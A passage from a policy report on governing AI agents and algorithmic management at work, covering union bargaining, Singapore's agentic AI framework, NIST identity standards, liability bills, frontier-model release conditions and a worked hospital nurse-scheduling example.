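Members with these provisions were more likely to report that they understood the tools and had a say in how their employer used technology. This is a correlation, and a strong union might cause both. Unions that prepared to strike were about seven percentage points more likely to have a provision, as were unions that invited members to bargaining sessions. Of members whose contracts dated from 2021 or earlier, 51% reported a provision, compared with 36% of those whose contracts dated from 2024 or 2025.

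Workers can also understand a system without having any influence over it. About a quarter of members said they understood how tracking tools affected their job but had no meaningful input into technology at work. Notice, explanation, and rights to see and correct data were each associated with a greater sense of influence. Limits on data collection were not, although they may still protect people who feel powerless.

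Most American workers have no union to bargain for them. TechEquity (2025), a group that campaigns on technology and economic inequality, calls collective action the most effective way to achieve structural change, but also looks for ways for workers without a union to gain a voice.

Employers can sometimes escape an agreement by moving the work. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) found that talks between employers and workers went better where something limited employers' ability to leave. AT&T's threat to West Virginia over its monitoring law fits that finding. An AI agent that answers calls may make leaving even easier, because the employer no longer needs to find staff elsewhere.

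### Identity, permissions, logs and a way to stop

Technical rules for agents start with the problem of telling an agent's actions apart from an employee's. If an agent works through an employee's account, the records may show the agent's actions as the employee's own. A nurse could then be blamed for a rota change she never made.

Singapore has the most detailed government guidance among the examples here. In January 2026, its digital ministry launched a governance framework for AI agents and called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

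The version of May 2026, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends four kinds of control that matter here:

- Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A central register should list every agent and its permissions.
- An agent should get only the access it needs, for a limited time. The person who authorises it should not be able to grant more access than they have themselves.
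- Logs should record what the agent did and on whose behalf.
- Staff should be able to take a faulty agent offline and limit the damage it can do.

IMDA, the Singapore agency behind the framework, prefers hard limits to written instructions. Telling an agent not to open the payroll protects it less than giving the agent no access to it, because an agent can misread or lose track of an instruction.

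An IMDA case study describes how Dayos, a software firm, decided what to delegate to an AI agent. It scored its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. By the same test, most employers would not delegate dismissals to an agent, because a mistaken dismissal is serious and hard to undo, and dismissals are rare enough for a person to examine each one.

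The framework also suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, because few refusals and fast responses may mean that nobody is really checking. This is sensible, but it puts reviewers under the same kind of monitoring as call-centre staff. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. A manager who often overrules a bad agent would stand out, so the employer would need a rule against punishing reviewers for disagreeing.

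The United States is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, proposes a project to apply existing security standards to agents. One is OAuth, which lets a program use part of an account without the password. The project would cover identity, permissions, delegation by a user, logs, and the sources of the data an agent relies on, and would produce a practical guide with worked examples.

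The draft imposes no duties, and many of its most important points are still questions, including how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The draft focuses on agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

Standards like these can have a large effect if governments or big customers put them in contracts, but they mainly cover security and accountability. An agent with a perfect log and tightly limited permissions can still give someone an exhausting rota, and the log may add to the records kept on staff.

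### Who pays when an agent causes harm

Among managers whose firms use algorithmic management, 28% told the OECD that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, which was their most common concern. AI agents make accountability harder to assign, because one company may build the model, another may build the product, and a third may choose the settings.

Several American proposals would put more of the cost on developers. The draft SAFE AI Act would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

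The word "unintended" could matter a lot to employees. Suppose an agent records an absence that never happened, and a worker loses shifts because of it. The worker might count as a third party, since the contract is between the employer and its supplier, and the agent's action was clearly a mistake. But if an employer tells the agent to cut the hours of everyone who refuses overtime, the agent is doing what the employer intended. The clause would then probably not help the worker, who would have to rely on employment law.

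The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a state bill that treats the most powerful models as products. The developer would count as the manufacturer unless someone else had substantially altered the model. Companies along the supply chain could also share liability, and a victim could then claim the full amount from any of them.

The institute also argues for strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove that the developer was careless. In a summary of that proposal, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms. Its main examples are catastrophes such as biological weapons. A worker who gets a low score from software has the same problem with evidence,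 but few people will sue over a week's lost shifts.

That is the main weakness of liability in this field. Contracts that rule out class actions, like Clipboard Health's, also make it hard for workers to combine claims for small, similar losses. A liability law would need to deal with such clauses to change how companies treat workers.

Insurers could act sooner. An insurer might refuse to cover an agent that has no logs or can make payments without approval, so the customer would have to add logs and an approval step before using it. However, insurers usually set prices from past claims, and agents are too new to have produced many. Insurers may also ask for more data about staff, as lorry insurers did.

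### Conditions on releasing the strongest models

Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so a government can reach them all quickly, and in 2026 the US government began to do so. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that these measures amount to licensing in practice.

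The episode shows that a government can act within days when it already has a suitable power. It is less reassuring as a model for regulation, because the order states that it imposes no licensing requirement and companies cannot easily tell what would satisfy the government.

Congress may give these powers a clearer legal basis. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill circulated by Anthropic could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now.

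Most of the practices in the earlier cases needed no advanced AI, so these conditions would do little about them. For example, a timer that reports when a worker has gone ten minutes without a scan would pass any test for catastrophic risk. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that an earlier federal draft also left most companies that only use AI outside its direct scope.

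Federal rules on model releases could weaken protection at work. The Senate draft would override state AI laws. If Congress defined those laws broadly enough to include ones like SB 947, workers would lose a rule about dismissal in exchange for a rule about which models a company may publish.

### A hospital buys a scheduling agent

Suppose a California hospital wants an agent to fill 1,000 nursing shifts a week. The agent would offer extra shifts, handle cancellations and recommend warnings for unreliable staff.

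The developer of the underlying model may already have given the government early access to check for catastrophic risks, but such a check would reveal almost nothing about nursing rotas, so release conditions have little effect here. The vendor that turns the model into a scheduling product has more influence. A duty to use protective defaults might require it to sell the agent with individual reliability scores switched off.

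The hospital then writes its requirements, which can include its own copy of the logs, notice before the vendor changes the model, and a way to take its data with it if it ends the contract. If a public health programme made these terms a condition of payment, hospitals that would not have thought of them would have to ask for them too.

Before signing the contract, managers show the design to nurses. The nurses point out that the software counts sick leave as a cancellation, and the hospital gets the vendor to change this while the vendor still wants the contract. Research on shift workers suggests that such talks can reveal things managers don't know. In *Participatory algorithmic management for worker well being*, some workers said their employers did not consistently track or use their preferences, and some wanted a person involved in scheduling. Managers also disagreed about what a fair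 schedule was.

The IT department gives the agent its own identity at installation. The agent can read rotas and qualifications but cannot open patients' records or change pay. Anyone on a short list of managers can stop it and restore the last approved rota.

The hospital also has to decide which shifts people will check. If a manager spent three minutes on each of the 1,000 shifts, the work would take 50 hours a week, and the manager would soon approve most of them without looking. If the agent fills 900 routine shifts by itself and asks the manager about the 100 changes made at short notice, the checks take five hours. Someone can then audit a sample of the routine shifts.

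In March a nurse cancels three shifts because of flu, and the agent recommends a warning. SB 947 applies here because it regulates what the software is used for. The hospital needs human oversight and other evidence, and a doctor's note would explain the absences. Without such a rule, the nurse would depend on her manager's goodwill or her union contract.

Finally, suppose the agent assigns a nurse without the right training to intensive care and a patient is injured. The patient could sue the hospital, which might try to recover the money from the vendor. The logs would help show whether the agent ignored the nurse's qualifications or the hospital had entered them wrongly. A law like the SAFE AI Act might also let the patient sue the model's developer.

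Almost none of these measures would help if the agent gradually offered extra shifts to cheaper temporary nurses. Permanent staff would lose income, but there would be no single decision they could challenge. Bargaining over how the hospital shares out shifts is most likely to prevent this.

### The case against acting early

An early rule may prohibit something useful. In a 15-day experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, a machine gave half the workers their lists of items to pick, and a person gave the other half theirs. Both assigned the lists in the same way. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* reports that workers thought the machine was fairer, and that those who got their lists from it picked about 16 to 18% more efficiently. A ban on assigning tasks by algorithm would have prevented that gain.

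The experiment is a good argument against banning software from assigning tasks, but it provides little evidence about discipline or pay. A rule covering only dismissal would not have affected the Alibaba system. Because the assignments were all made the same way, the experiment shows how workers reacted to the idea of an algorithm. Workers who later learned that the software had treated them unfairly might react differently.

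Early rules can also spread monitoring, as the American logging rule did in trucking. If a rule required offices to log everything an AI agent does, the logs could also show, minute by minute, what the people working with it do. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by specifying who may read the logs, for what purpose and for how long.

Compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones, which is partly why large haulage companies supported the logging rule. Rules for agents could favour large firms in the same way if each hospital had to commission its own audit or each small vendor needed a legal department.

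The usual response to concerns about cost is to exempt small employers, but this leaves their workers unprotected. It would be better to base an employer's duties on how much the agent's decisions affect workers. A café that uses an agent to suggest a rota would have little to do, while any employer that uses one to recommend dismissals would have to keep the evidence and have a person make the decision. Free standards and model contracts would lower the cost further, and duties on vendors would spread it across many customers.

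Nobody can be sure of the right time to regulate. An analysis by the California State Assembly quotes a warning that early measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, while waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk. That warning is about the most powerful models, where a mistake could be catastrophic. Mistakes in workplace rules are usually easier to correct, if the law is easy to amend.

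Lawmakers have reason to start with measures that produce evidence and are easy to reverse, such as notice to staff, records they can inspect and published figures on how often reviewers overrule an agent. If the figures showed after three years that agents made few mistakes and reviewers caught them, lawmakers could relax the rules. If agents made many mistakes and reviewers missed them, lawmakers would have better grounds for a ban than they had for banning office monitoring in 1987.
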